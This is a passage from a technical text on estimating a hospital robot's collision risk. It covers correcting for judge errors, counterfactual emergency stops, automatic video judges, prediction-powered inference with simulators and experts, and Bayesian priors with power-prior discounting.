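failures. The robot looks almost three times as dangerous as it is, and about two-thirds of the reported failures never happened.

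If the assessors know the error rates, they can correct the result. Let $q$ be the reported failure rate, $s$ the share of failures that judges catch, and $f$ the share of safe runs that they wrongly flag. Since $q = sp + f(1-p)$, the true rate is

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.00145 - 0.001}{0.9 - 0.001} \approx 0.0005,$$

which is the correct 5 in 10,000.

The formula becomes unstable when $f$ is about as large as the true failure rate or larger, because the analyst is then subtracting two nearly equal numbers. Even if the error rates were known exactly, chance would typically move the corrected count by three or four failures in this example. About one time in 20, the judges would report nine or fewer failures, and the corrected count would be negative. The formula also becomes unreliable when $s$ is close to $f$, because the judges can then barely tell failures from safe runs.

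In practice, the assessors also have to estimate $f$, and this matters more. If the judges wrongly flagged 2 of 2,000 runs known to be safe, the estimate would be 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.01% to 0.36%. Among 10,000 runs, that means about 1 to 36 false flags, which is too uncertain a number to usefully subtract from 14.5.

Real disagreement rates are higher still. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models*, separate reviewers rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs. They disagreed with the original evaluators about success in 2.31% of cases and about the more detailed questions in 6.25%. This much disagreement matters little when comparing robots that fail often, as the study did, but 2.31% is 23 times the failure rate that the hospital robot's maker claims.

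Reviewing the flagged runs again is usually better than using the formula. Three judges could watch every run and flag anything doubtful, and a more careful panel could review each run that at least one judge flagged. If the judges' errors were independent, they would together miss only 1 failure in 1,000 and send about 35 of the 10,000 runs to the panel. The panel could use extra camera angles or force measurements, which would be too expensive for every run, but it would not see failures that all three judges missed.

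The clean record over the 400 crossings is weaker evidence if the judges could have missed contacts. If they would have caught 90% of contacts, the upper bound on the failure probability rises from 7.5 to about 8.3 per 1,000. If they would have caught only half, it doubles to 15. Wrongly flagging one crossing as a contact would raise the original bound to about 11.8.

### What would have happened without the intervention

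Nobody had to stop the hospital robot during its 400 crossings. If an attendant had pressed the emergency stop four times, the record would still contain no contacts, but perhaps only because the attendant intervened. The assessors would then need to decide what the robot would have done without those stops.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a procedure for this problem. Their example is a program that monitors an automated car and either allows each planned movement or intervenes. The procedure has four steps:

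1. Log every decision, with the software version, the operating conditions and the data available at that moment.
2. Before looking at the results, write a rule for when intervention is right, independently of the program's own score. In their example, it is right only if continuing would break a stated safety condition.
3. If the program allowed the movement and nobody else intervened, apply the rule to what actually happened. If it intervened, use the data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it.
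4. Select the decisions made under the operating conditions of interest, and count the unnecessary interventions and the missed ones separately.

In the paper's invented example, 50,000 decisions include 2 of each kind of error. Salako and Muhammad use counts like these to calculate conservative reliability bounds, which a later section covers.

The third step is the difficult one because a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. The reconstruction depends on a model of the robot and of the people around it. Suppose the hospital robot is moving at 1 metre per second when somebody steps out 0.9 metres ahead and stands still. Once it starts braking, it needs 0.5 metres to stop. It stops 10 centimetres short of the person if it reacts in 0.3 seconds, but hits them if it takes 0.5 seconds. An expert cannot tell from the video which of these reaction times the robot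 would have had, because the reaction never happened.

Replaying the sensor data through the robot's software can narrow down the reaction time, but it cannot show whether the person would have stepped back. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that such verdicts depend on a model and may not be definitive, but their calculations treat the verdicts as correct. The hospital's assessors should calculate the result under both favourable and unfavourable assumptions. The upper bound stays at 7.5 per 1,000 if none of the four stops prevented a contact, and rises to about 15.7 if two did.

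Human judges should also see only the part of the recording before the button was pressed. If they see the patient stumble a second later, they could judge the stop to be more necessary than it seemed at the time.

### Choosing the better of two robots

People often find it easier to say which of two runs was better than to score either one. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this idea on real robots. Evaluators at seven universities compared seven policies, the learned models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. For each comparison, an evaluator chose a task and a scene, ran two policies one after the other without knowing which they were, and said which did better. The evaluator also gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and explained the preference in writing.

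To turn the preferences into a ranking, analysts can use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}.$$

A difference of 1 in ability means the better policy wins 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to allow for differences in task difficulty and for policies that are better at some tasks than others.

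Evaluators made 612 paired comparisons, each between two of seven robot policies. To check the resulting rankings, they also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs, and all seven were ranked by average progress. The rankings from paired comparisons matched this reference ranking better than those from a conventional test on 17 fixed tasks, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. However, the reference ranking came from the same evaluators and tasks, which gave the paired comparisons an advantage.

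In 11% of comparisons, the preference did not match the progress scores, and the written explanations show why. Evaluators often preferred the policy that moved more quickly or decisively, even when both policies had made equal progress. In a hospital corridor, the quicker robot could be more dangerous, so the assessors would have to tell judges to compare only safety.

Paired comparisons could help the assessors check whether retraining made the hospital robot worse. The assessors could stage 40 encounters with each version and show judges the recordings in matched pairs. If the judges considered the new version safer in 28 pairs, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 60 times. Contact counts might not show any difference, because they might be zero for both versions. But a preference cannot support the maker's claim of fewer than 1 contact in 1,000 crossings,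 because the better of two robots may still be unsafe.

### How automatic judges compare with people

Watching thousands of recordings takes so long that researchers often give the job to a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images or video. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 automatic judges on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best model scored 0.77. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether small parts fit together, none scored above 0.60. These scores probably overstate the models' accuracy, because the study left out the ambiguous middle grades from three of its sources.

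The models did well at detecting that the robot had moved the wrong object, but badly at detecting whether two things had touched, which is what the hospital needs to judge. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best model alone in that test, so adding models barely helped.

A judge can have high accuracy and still be useless if most of the attempts it is tested on have the same outcome. One specialised model had a published accuracy of about 81%, but about 80% of the attempts in its original test were failures. When Navasardyan and colleagues tested it on 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures. Reviewers should ask for the error rates on successes and on failures, or at least for kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. For example, *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that an automatic judge gave the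 same score as people on 88% of more than 5,000 videos, with a kappa of 0.73 when large disagreements were weighted more heavily.

The direction of the errors also varies. The model whose reasoning Navasardyan and colleagues examined tended to assume success when the video was unclear. *OSCAR* (2026) compared GPT-5's verdicts with human ones on 100 real clips from RoboArena and found the opposite tendency, with GPT-5 recognising 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes. Assessors therefore cannot apply a correction from another study and have to measure the errors on recordings of their own robot.

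An automatic judge may also be better at spotting obvious failures than at grading the uneventful runs that make up most of a safety record. Xue and colleagues' scoring program correlated with human ratings at 0.79 across all videos, but at only 0.59 among successful runs.

With the error rates from *OSCAR*, an automatic judge would flag about 3,400 of the 10,000 runs as failures, when only 5 really are. It could still serve as a first filter, cutting the number of runs people have to watch by about two-thirds, but it would miss one real failure in ten. Newer models may do better. If the assessors need a failure rate rather than a list of suspicious runs, they can also have people judge a random sample and use the results to correct the rate estimated from the automatic verdicts. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference.

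## Correcting simulation and expert predictions with real trials

Assessors can correct a simulator in much the same way as they correct an automatic judge. They run the real robot in a limited number of situations, reproduce each trial in simulation, and measure how much the simulated results differ from the real ones. A real trial with a simulated copy is called a paired trial. Assessors then use these differences to adjust the results of the many simulated runs that have no real counterpart.

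### Averaging, measuring the error, subtracting it

Suppose the hospital wants to know how often the robot passes within 30 centimetres of somebody during visiting hours. The robot makes 100 supervised crossings of the corridor during those hours, and the assessors rebuild each one in the simulator from its recording. A ceiling camera has recorded the corridor at 1,900 other moments during those hours, and the assessors simulate a crossing for each.

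1. They average the simulated results without a real counterpart. The simulated robot passes too close in 152 of the 1,900 crossings, or 8%.
2. They measure the simulator's error on the pairs. The real robot passed too close 15 times in 100 and the simulated one 10 times, so the simulator's rate is 5 percentage points too low.
3. They subtract the error of −5 points from the 8%, which gives 13%.

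This is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientists who have a few good measurements and many cheap predictions. If $Y_i$ is the real result of paired trial $i$ (1 for a close pass, 0 otherwise), $f(X_i)$ the simulated result under the same conditions, and $\tilde X_j$ the conditions of an unpaired run, the estimate is

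$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big),$$

with an approximate 95% interval of

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}.$$

The first variance describes how much the simulator's error varies from pair to pair, and the second how much the simulated results themselves vary.

The 100 real crossings alone would give an estimate of 15%, plus or minus 7.0 points. The 1,900 simulated crossings alone would give 8%, plus or minus 1.2 points, but that margin is narrow only because it leaves out the simulator's errors. The corrected estimate is 13%, plus or minus 5.9 points. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs, so another million simulated crossings would hardly reduce it.

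### When the interval is valid

The method does not require an accurate simulator. An inaccurate one widens the interval, but the correction still removes its average error. The interval does depend on three other conditions.

- The paired and unpaired conditions must come from the same mix of situations, and it must be the mix that the assessors care about. If the 100 real crossings took place on quiet afternoons and the camera recorded busy ones, the measured error may not apply to the other runs. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some differences between the two mixes, but the assessors then have to know what kind of difference it is.
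- Nobody may have used the paired results to build or adjust the simulator. If engineers tune it until it reproduces the 100 crossings, its error on those will be smaller than on the other 1,900. They would need new pairs to measure the error afterwards.
- The formula with 1.96 relies on the averages following a bell curve, which requires enough independent trials and enough variation in the results. This condition fails badly when failures are rare.

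### Letting the pairs set the weight

A poor simulator can do worse than widen the interval slightly. Subtracting predictions that have little to do with the real results adds their noise to the estimate, and the interval can become wider than with the real trials alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n).$$

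Here $\bar Y$ is the average real result, $\bar f_n$ is the average simulated result on the pairs, and $\bar f_N$ is the average on the unpaired runs. A weight of 0 leaves out the simulated results, and a weight of 1 gives the estimate above.

The pairs themselves show which weight is best. If $c$ is the covariance of the simulated and real results, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\big(\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda c + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\big) + \frac{1}{N}\lambda^2\sigma_f^2 .$$

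Setting its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives

$$\lambda^* = \frac{c}{\sigma_f^2}\cdot\frac{N}{n+N}.$$

Putting this weight back into the variance, and writing $r = c/(\sigma_Y\sigma_f)$ for the correlation between simulated and real results, leaves

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - r^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right).$$

The part before the bracket is the variance from real trials alone, so the bracket shows how much the simulator helps. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves this result for robot testing. It treats the simulator's output as a control variate, a quantity that is easier to obtain than the one being estimated and correlated with it.

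In the hospital example, 8 of the 100 crossings were too close both in reality and in simulation. The covariance is therefore $0.08 - 0.15 \times 0.10 = 0.065$, the best weight is about 0.69, and the correlation is about 0.6. With $n = 100$ and $N = 1{,}900$, the bracket is

$$1 - 0.36 \times 0.95 \approx 0.66.$$

The variance falls by about 34%, and the margin of error shrinks from 7.0 points to about 5.7. Getting the same margin from real trials alone would take 152 crossings instead of 100.

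The next table shows how many real crossings the 100 pairs are worth at other correlations.

| Correlation on the pairs | With 1,900 further simulated crossings | With unlimited simulated crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.6 | 152 | 156 |
| 0.9 | 434 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 1,451 | 5,025 |

Improving the simulator helps far more than adding simulated runs. A simulator is better for this purpose if its results correlate more closely with real ones, even if they are biased. For example, a simulator whose distances were always 20 centimetres too short would correlate perfectly with reality, and the subtraction would remove its bias. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) goes further and raises the possibility that deliberately mismatched simulators, which have helped in training robots, might also help in testing them.

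Simulation can add very little to real trials when simulated and real results are weakly correlated. Luo and colleagues tested how closely a four-legged robot followed commands to move at a given speed. Across 200 pairs, the simulated and real errors had a correlation of 0.07, and adding 400 simulated runs reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 pairs could no longer count towards the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

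This weight comes from the trials, whereas assessors choose the discount factors in the next section by judgement. That is an advantage only if the pairs contain enough information to estimate a correlation.

### SureSim's test on robot arms

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) reports the most careful trial of the method on physical robots. Its version of the method, SureSim, estimates how well a robot arm picks up and puts down different objects. The researchers tested two policies. One had learned to put a tomato on a plate from 200 demonstrations, and they tested how well it handled other objects. The other was $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further to put seven kinds of object into a box, using 40 demonstrations of each.

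The team collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and ran the real arm on each from several starting positions. They scored each run from 0 to 1, giving 0.5 if the arm picked up the object but didn't place it. To pair simulated runs with real ones, they generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph, scaled it to the right size, and matched the simulated cameras, table and starting positions to the real ones. A single simulated run predicts a single real run poorly, so they simulated 20 starts within a two-centimetre square around each real start and averaged the scores. For the unpaired simulations, they used over 2,100 object models from an existing collection.

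The tomato policy's simulated and real scores had a correlation of about 0.7. With 60 pairs and 700 further simulated objects, SureSim reduced the width of the 90% interval for the policy's average score from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching the same width with real trials alone would have taken more trials, and SureSim needed over 25% fewer. For $\pi_0$, with a correlation of about 0.59, it needed over 20% fewer.

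These savings are smaller than the variance suggests. For the tomato policy, the simulator's errors varied only about half as much as the real scores, so the formula with 1.96 would have predicted a saving of more than 40%. Part of the difference is probably due to SureSim's safer interval, which does not assume a bell curve. For each possible value of the average, SureSim runs an imaginary game in which a gambler bets against that value as the results come in. If the value is correct, the game is fair or worse for the gambler, so the chance of ever multiplying the stake by ten is at most 10%. The method rules out every value against which the gambler multiplies the stake by ten, and the remaining values form a 90% interval that is valid for any number of trials.

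That guarantee matters because the best weight has to be estimated. Badithela and colleagues generated artificial data with a known average and checked the intervals that Luo and colleagues calculate from an estimated weight and variance. In some settings, these intervals contained the true average less often than their stated confidence level, and adding simulated data made the shortfall worse. SureSim's intervals met the stated level in every setting tested. An assessor with few pairs should either use an interval with this guarantee or choose the weight from some of the trials and calculate the estimate from the rest.

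In one experiment, simulation did not help at all. When $\pi_0$ started from three easy positions, its average real score was 0.983. The simulator's average was close, at 0.93, but the correlation between real and simulated scores was about −0.05 because the real robot succeeded so consistently that there was almost no variation to predict. The simulator's errors varied twice as much as the real scores, and no number of simulated runs made the interval narrower than with real trials alone. A robot nearly good enough for a hospital would have the same problem, but more severely.

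The experiment's weakest assumption is that the 120 real objects and the 2,100 online models come from the same mix, which the researchers acknowledge they could not ensure. In the second experiment, $\pi_0$'s average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects but 0.77 on the others. The difference may be due to chance, but if the online objects were harder, the method would have lowered the estimate by nearly five points for a reason unrelated to the real objects. A hospital can avoid this by recording all the conditions in the same corridor at the same hours and choosing at random which ones to pair.

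### Newer versions

Xu and colleagues used the same estimator for a robot arm that grasps a block shaped like the letter E. They checked it against 300 real runs for each of two policies, a number few studies can manage. The first policy succeeded in 65% of its 300 runs. Three separate sets of 20 real runs gave estimates of 75%, 55% and 75%, which became 70%, 66% and 71% after correction with 1,000 simulated runs. The correction reduced the standard deviation of the three estimates from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for this policy, and from 5.8 to 2.9 for the other.

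Three sets are too few to measure a spread reliably. Spreads this small would normally require a correlation above 0.95 under the variance formula, far higher than SureSim's, so luck probably played a part. The corrected estimates for the first policy varied less than the uncorrected ones, but their average (69.0%) was no closer to the truth than the uncorrected average (68.3%).

Real trials often can't be paired with matching simulations, for example because nobody recorded exactly where everything stood. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the paired simulation with a learned predictor. It trains the predictor on any available related results, such as those from simulated runs, earlier software versions or other places, then measures the predictor's error on trials of the current system and subtracts it. To use every trial without testing the predictor on its own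 training data, it splits the trials into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others.

Using results from the United States to help estimate a driving system's performance in Germany reduced the variance of the estimate by 15% to 20%. Using results from five earlier versions to help assess a sixth reduced it by 38.4%, although a detailed simulation stood in for the real world in that test. The method again needed no paired data in a test on a real robot arm stacking blocks, which used 100 real runs and 5,000 simulated runs of a different policy.

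This partly resolves what the hospital could do with the 250 crossings from before the retraining. The assessors could use them to train a predictor of close passes without counting any of them as evidence about the new version. If the retraining changed the robot completely, the predictor would be useless, but its errors would show up in the later crossings and the weight given to its predictions would fall towards zero.

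### Why agreement between averages is not enough

Developers of simulators often report very high correlations that assessors cannot use in the variance formula, which requires the correlation between individual trials of one robot. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a learned video model that predicted the success rates of six policies with a correlation of 0.983. *DreamFAR* (2026) reports 0.71 across six combinations of policy and task, with a simulator that tended to be too optimistic. Both figures are correlations between a handful of averages.

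The correlation between simulated and real results across robots can differ completely from the correlation across one robot's trials. Suppose a simulator predicts the right number of failures for each of six robots but scatters them at random among each robot's trials. The correlation is 1 across robots but 0 across the trials of any one robot, and the best weight for the simulator's predictions is also 0. An assessor might still trust the simulator's average for a seventh robot because of this record, but only after judging that the seventh resembles the other six. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, likewise says that developers should check their predictions against paired real outcomes and state what they are comparing.

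### An expert in the simulator's place

Prediction-powered inference works with any rule that turns a trial's conditions into a prediction, as long as the rule does not depend on the outcomes. A porter's estimate of the chance of a close pass, made after watching the corridor for a few seconds, seems to qualify. All the robot studies above used simulators or learned models, so this use of experts is an untested inference from the mathematics.

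The assessors could show the porter 400 short clips in random order. One hundred would come from the paired crossings and stop before the robot reaches the junction, and 300 would show moments with no real crossing. If his predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with the real results, the variance would fall by $0.25 \times 0.75$, or about 19%, as much as it would with 23 extra real crossings. Judging the clips would take him more than three hours at half a minute each, so the hospital should only do this if real trials are expensive or dangerous.

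Unlike the panel, this method hardly depends on how well calibrated an expert is. If all of the porter's percentages are 20 points too high, the subtraction removes the excess, and if he exaggerates the differences between crossings, the weight shrinks. He only has to tell which crossings are riskier. The detector engineer, who got almost no weight on the panel because his ranges were far too narrow, might be very good at this.

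However, the porter's consistency matters more than usual. The clips should be in random order, because if he sees the 100 paired clips first and grows more cautious as he tires, the error measured on them will not apply to the rest. He must also not have watched the real crossings. Otherwise he would partly remember the paired results, and his measured accuracy would be higher than his accuracy on the other clips.

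The weighting formula from *Sim2Val* can handle several predictors at once, so the assessors could combine the porter, the nurse and the simulator and estimate all three weights from the trials. Here too, a second expert adds little if their predictions are similar to the first's. If the porter and the nurse each have a correlation of 0.5 with the results and their predictions are uncorrelated with each other, together they can reduce the variance by up to 50%. If their predictions have a correlation of 0.8, the limit is 28%, only slightly above the 25% for either one alone. With 100 pairs and only a few close passes among them, the assessors should keep the number of predictors small, since the weights would otherwise fit chance patterns.

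None of this can correct the panel's earlier answers. The nurse's estimate of 200 contacts per 100,000 crossings is the same for every crossing, so it cannot distinguish a risky crossing from a safe one and has zero covariance with the results. Assessors can only use an overall estimate like this as a prior.

### Four hundred agreements and a rare failure

The maker's claim is about contacts, which are much rarer than close passes. Suppose the assessors reproduce all 400 original crossings in simulation and no pair has a contact in either version. The 20,000 other simulated runs had 10 contacts. The average error on the pairs is zero, so the corrected estimate stays at 0.5 contacts per 1,000 crossings. The errors also don't vary, and the formula with 1.96 gives an interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 appears to be proved.

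The interval is wrong because, even after 400 agreements, the rate of disagreement could still be about 7.5 in 1,000, by the same calculation as for a clean record. Every one of those disagreements could be a real contact that the simulator misses. The assessors already knew from the 400 real crossings that the contact rate could be about that high, so the 20,000 simulated runs have added nothing. A data-driven weight does not help either, because with no contacts in the pairs, the covariance and the variances are all zero, and the formula for the weight becomes zero divided by zero. An interval like SureSim's would avoid the false precision but would be too wide to support the claim.

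Collecting more pairs is a poor solution. The real contact rate cannot exceed the simulated rate plus the rate of real contacts that the simulator misses. Even if the simulated rate of 0.5 per 1,000 were exact, the assessors would still have to show that missed contacts occur less than 0.5 times per 1,000 crossings. This takes about 5,990 pairs with no missed contact, twice the 2,995 real crossings without contact that would support the claim without a simulator.

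The 20,000 runs therefore cannot support the claim without a further assumption about how many real contacts the simulator misses. The upper bound on the simulated rate was about 0.85 per 1,000. If the simulator reproduces a share $s$ of real contacts, the real rate is at most $0.85/s$ per 1,000, which is below the claimed limit only if $s$ is more than about 85%.

Staged trials could provide some evidence for that. The assessors could make the real robot hit a padded dummy and check whether the simulated robot does the same. If the simulator reproduced 19 contacts out of 19, they could be 95% confident that it reproduces more than 85% of staged contacts. The simulated rate is also a 95% bound, so the confidence that both bounds hold is at least 90%. Nineteen collisions with a dummy cost much less to run than thousands of crossings. But somebody has to judge whether they resemble the contacts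 that would happen in normal use, and if the simulator doesn't include drip stands, it will miss contacts with them however well it reproduces contacts with the dummy.

### Measuring distance instead of contact

Another option is to take a measurement on every crossing, such as the closest distance between the robot and a person. The number of contacts is nearly always zero, but this distance varies, so even 100 pairs can give a useful estimate of the correlation.

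Luo and colleagues obtained their best result in *Sim2Val* with this kind of measure. They rebuilt 138 real drives through road junctions in a simulator and added 781 drives that were only simulated. For the average closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 real drives to reach the same precision.

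The traffic alone could account for much of that correlation, because at an empty junction the nearest vehicle is far away both in reality and in a reconstruction of the same scene. For safety, the assessors need to know whether the simulator is right when the gap is small. They should calculate the correlation separately for situations that produce narrow gaps, and stage more of them if there are too few. Staged encounters don't represent normal use, so the assessors should estimate their results separately and then weight them by how often such encounters happen.

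The average distance is also a poor guide to how often contact occurs. Suppose two robots both keep an average gap of 80 centimetres, with gaps that follow bell curves with standard deviations of 20 and 30 centimetres. The first would reach a gap of zero about 0.03 times in 1,000 crossings, and the second about 3.8 times, more than a hundred times as often. *Sim2Val* and *X4Val* both estimate averages and leave rare, extreme outcomes to future work. The original method of Angelopoulos and colleagues can also estimate quantiles, such as the gap that the robot falls below on 1 crossing in 20. But for a gap that it falls below on only 1 crossing in 1,000, 400 pairs would again contain almost no relevant cases.

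Assessors can work towards an estimate of how often contacts happen by first estimating how often the gap between the robot and a person falls below 50 centimetres, then 30, then 10. Extrapolating from narrow gaps to contacts depends on an assumption about how the robot fails. If it detects everybody but sometimes brakes late, narrow gaps are probably a fair predictor of contacts. But if it occasionally fails to detect a person, it may still keep a comfortable distance from everyone else, and hundreds of wide gaps would not help assessors predict the next collision.

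## Setting the weight of expert judgement and simulation in a Bayesian estimate

The paired trials could not settle the maker's claim because none of the 400 crossings involved a contact. The assessors still have the panel's estimate, the clean record and the 20,000 simulated crossings. Bayes' rule can combine all three, but someone has to decide how far to trust each of them, and that decision can affect the result more than the data do.

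### Turning the panel's answer into a prior

The usual prior for a failure probability $p$ is a beta distribution, Beta($a$, $b$), whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. It is popular because updating it requires only addition. After $k$ contacts in $n$ crossings, Beta($a$, $b$) becomes Beta($a+k$, $b+n-k$).

The assessors choose $a$ and $b$ to reproduce the panel's numbers. With performance weights, the panel's 95% value was about 7.9 times its median. Setting $a = 0.5$ gives a ratio of 8.4, which is close enough. Changing $b$ then moves the whole distribution up or down, and $b = 250$ matches its 95% value to the panel's.

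Suppose the maker's statistician submits Beta(0.5, 1000) as a summary of the same panel.

| | Median, contacts per 1,000 crossings | 95% value | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's pooled answer | 0.98 | 7.7 | 50% |
| Beta(0.5, 250) | 0.91 | 7.7 | 52% |
| Beta(0.5, 1000) | 0.23 | 1.9 | 84% |

The maker's version of the prior is too optimistic by a factor of four. The two curves have the same shape on a logarithmic scale, so a plot without numbers on its axis would not reveal the mistake. Comparing three values from the maker's version with the panel's reveals it immediately, and reviewers should ask for that comparison whenever somebody presents a fitted prior. The calculations below use both versions because reviewers will often receive a prior like the maker's without the experts' original answers.

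### How many crossings an opinion is worth

The effective sample size of a prior is the number of real trials to which it is equivalent. For a beta distribution it is $n_0 = a + b$, and the posterior mean shows why:

$$\frac{a+k}{n_0+n} = \frac{n_0}{n_0+n}\cdot\frac{a}{n_0} + \frac{n}{n_0+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n}.$$

This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate. When each prior is combined separately with 400 real crossings, the panel's gets 38% of the weight and the maker's gets 71%. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) uses the same average for events that happen at some rate over time, and expresses the strength of an opinion as a length of observation. A good way to ask an expert for this strength is, "How many crossings would you have to watch before you trusted the count as much as your own estimate?"

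The 400 clean crossings update the panel's prior to Beta(0.5, 650) and the maker's to Beta(0.5, 1400). Confidence in the claim rises from 0.52 to 0.75 under the panel's prior and from 0.84 to 0.91 under the maker's. If the hospital requires 0.95, the robot needs about 1,670 clean crossings in total under the panel's prior and about 920 under the maker's. The misfitted prior would therefore let the maker run 750 fewer crossings.

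An estimate that leaves out expert opinion still needs a prior. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and gives a confidence of 0.33 after the 400 crossings. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard way to express ignorance, gives 0.63. To estimate a sensor's failure probability, BMW adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials. This rule comes from the uniform prior, so the estimate contains no expert opinion. Werling and colleagues describe that prior as generally conservative.

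### A weaker prior that gives a stronger answer

An assessor who gives the maker's prior less weight out of distrust can make it easier for the robot to pass. For example, the assessor might keep the prior's mean of 0.5 contacts per 1,000 crossings but cut its effective sample size to a fifth, which gives Beta(0.1, 200). After 400 clean crossings, confidence in the claim is then about 0.95 instead of 0.91, and the robot passes.

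The mistake is to treat the mean and sample size as a full description of the distribution. When $a$ is far below 1, most of the probability is close to zero. The median of Beta(0.1, 200) is about 3 contacts per million crossings, nearly 80 times lower than the maker's median, while a small chance of very high rates keeps the mean at 0.5 per 1,000. Before any data, this supposedly weaker prior already gives the claim a probability of 0.88, although no expert on the panel expressed anything like that confidence.

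To weaken the prior properly, the assessor can raise its density to the power 0.2, which flattens the curve and gives Beta(0.9, 200.8). Confidence in the claim is then 0.22 before the crossings and 0.50 after them. The assessor can catch the error by checking that weakening a favourable prior has not made the claim more probable before any data are added.

### Discounting the simulated runs

Statisticians who plan clinical trials often want to borrow data from patients in an earlier trial without treating them as fully comparable. One of their standard tools is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the outside data to a power $\delta$ between 0 and 1, called the discount factor:

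$$\pi(p \mid D_s, \delta) \propto L(p \mid D_s)^{\delta}\,\pi_0(p).$$

For the robot, $D_s$ is the simulated record and $\pi_0$ is the expert prior. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* stresses that $\pi_0$ must represent what people believed before they saw the outside data. With $\delta = 0$ the simulation has no effect, and with $\delta = 1$ each simulated run counts as much as a real one. For pass-or-fail data the discount simply multiplies the counts, as *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows. Adding the real crossings gives the full three-source estimate,

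$$\text{Beta}\big(a + \delta k_s + k_r,\; b + \delta(n_s-k_s) + (n_r-k_r)\big),$$

where the subscripts stand for simulated and real.

*The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, which borrows data from one drug trial for another, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps a very large outside data set from outweighing a small current one, and it allows for differences between the two. Both reasons apply to a simulator that can produce 20,000 runs overnight. Discounting each run to 2% of its full weight makes them count as 400 runs, the same as the number of real crossings, and makes the simulated contacts count as a fifth of one contact.

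| Discount factor | Simulated runs count as | Confidence, panel's prior | Confidence, maker's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 400 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 25% | 5,000 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 20,000 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

At a discount factor of 2%, the simulation hardly changes the result. With the maker's prior it slightly lowers confidence, because the added fifth of a contact lowers it more than the 400 extra runs raise it. When the simulation counts at full weight, the experts' priors and the real crossings have little effect. The robot meets the hospital's requirement of 0.95 once the discount factor reaches about 23% with the maker's prior, or about 37% with the panel's. Whether the robot goes into service therefore depends on the discount factor, which nobody can observe.

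*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* says the main criticism of the method is that the discount is hard to choose. For the robot, whoever judges the simulator's relevance will usually choose the discount, so it is also an expert judgement, even if the report lists it under simulation. The assessors should set it before they see how it affects the result. They should also report the value at which the verdict changes, because outsiders can dispute a specific claim such as "each simulated run would have to count for at least 37% of a real one".

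A discount also cannot correct a bias, because it makes the simulated runs count as fewer runs but leaves their failure rate at 0.5 per 1,000. If the simulator reproduces only half of all real contacts, the 10 contacts should have been 20. With the panel's prior and a discount factor of 25%, correcting the count to 20 lowers confidence from 0.92 to 0.58. Assessors who know of such a bias should correct the counts first, then use the discount for the remaining uncertainty.

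The same method applies to the 250 crossings from before the retraining. With the panel's prior and no simulation, excluding them gives a confidence of 0.63, and counting them fully gives 0.75. Here the engineers who know what the retraining changed can set the discount, but even with no discount the confidence is far short of 0.95.

### Why two data sets cannot set their own discount

*Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that treating the discount as unknown and estimating it from the data achieves little when there is only one outside data set and one current one. If the discount has a uniform prior and the two data sets agree perfectly, its posterior approaches Beta(1.5, 1), which has a mean of only 0.6, as both sets grow without limit. The paper explains that analysts are trying to estimate the variation between data sets from only two examples, however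 many runs each contains.

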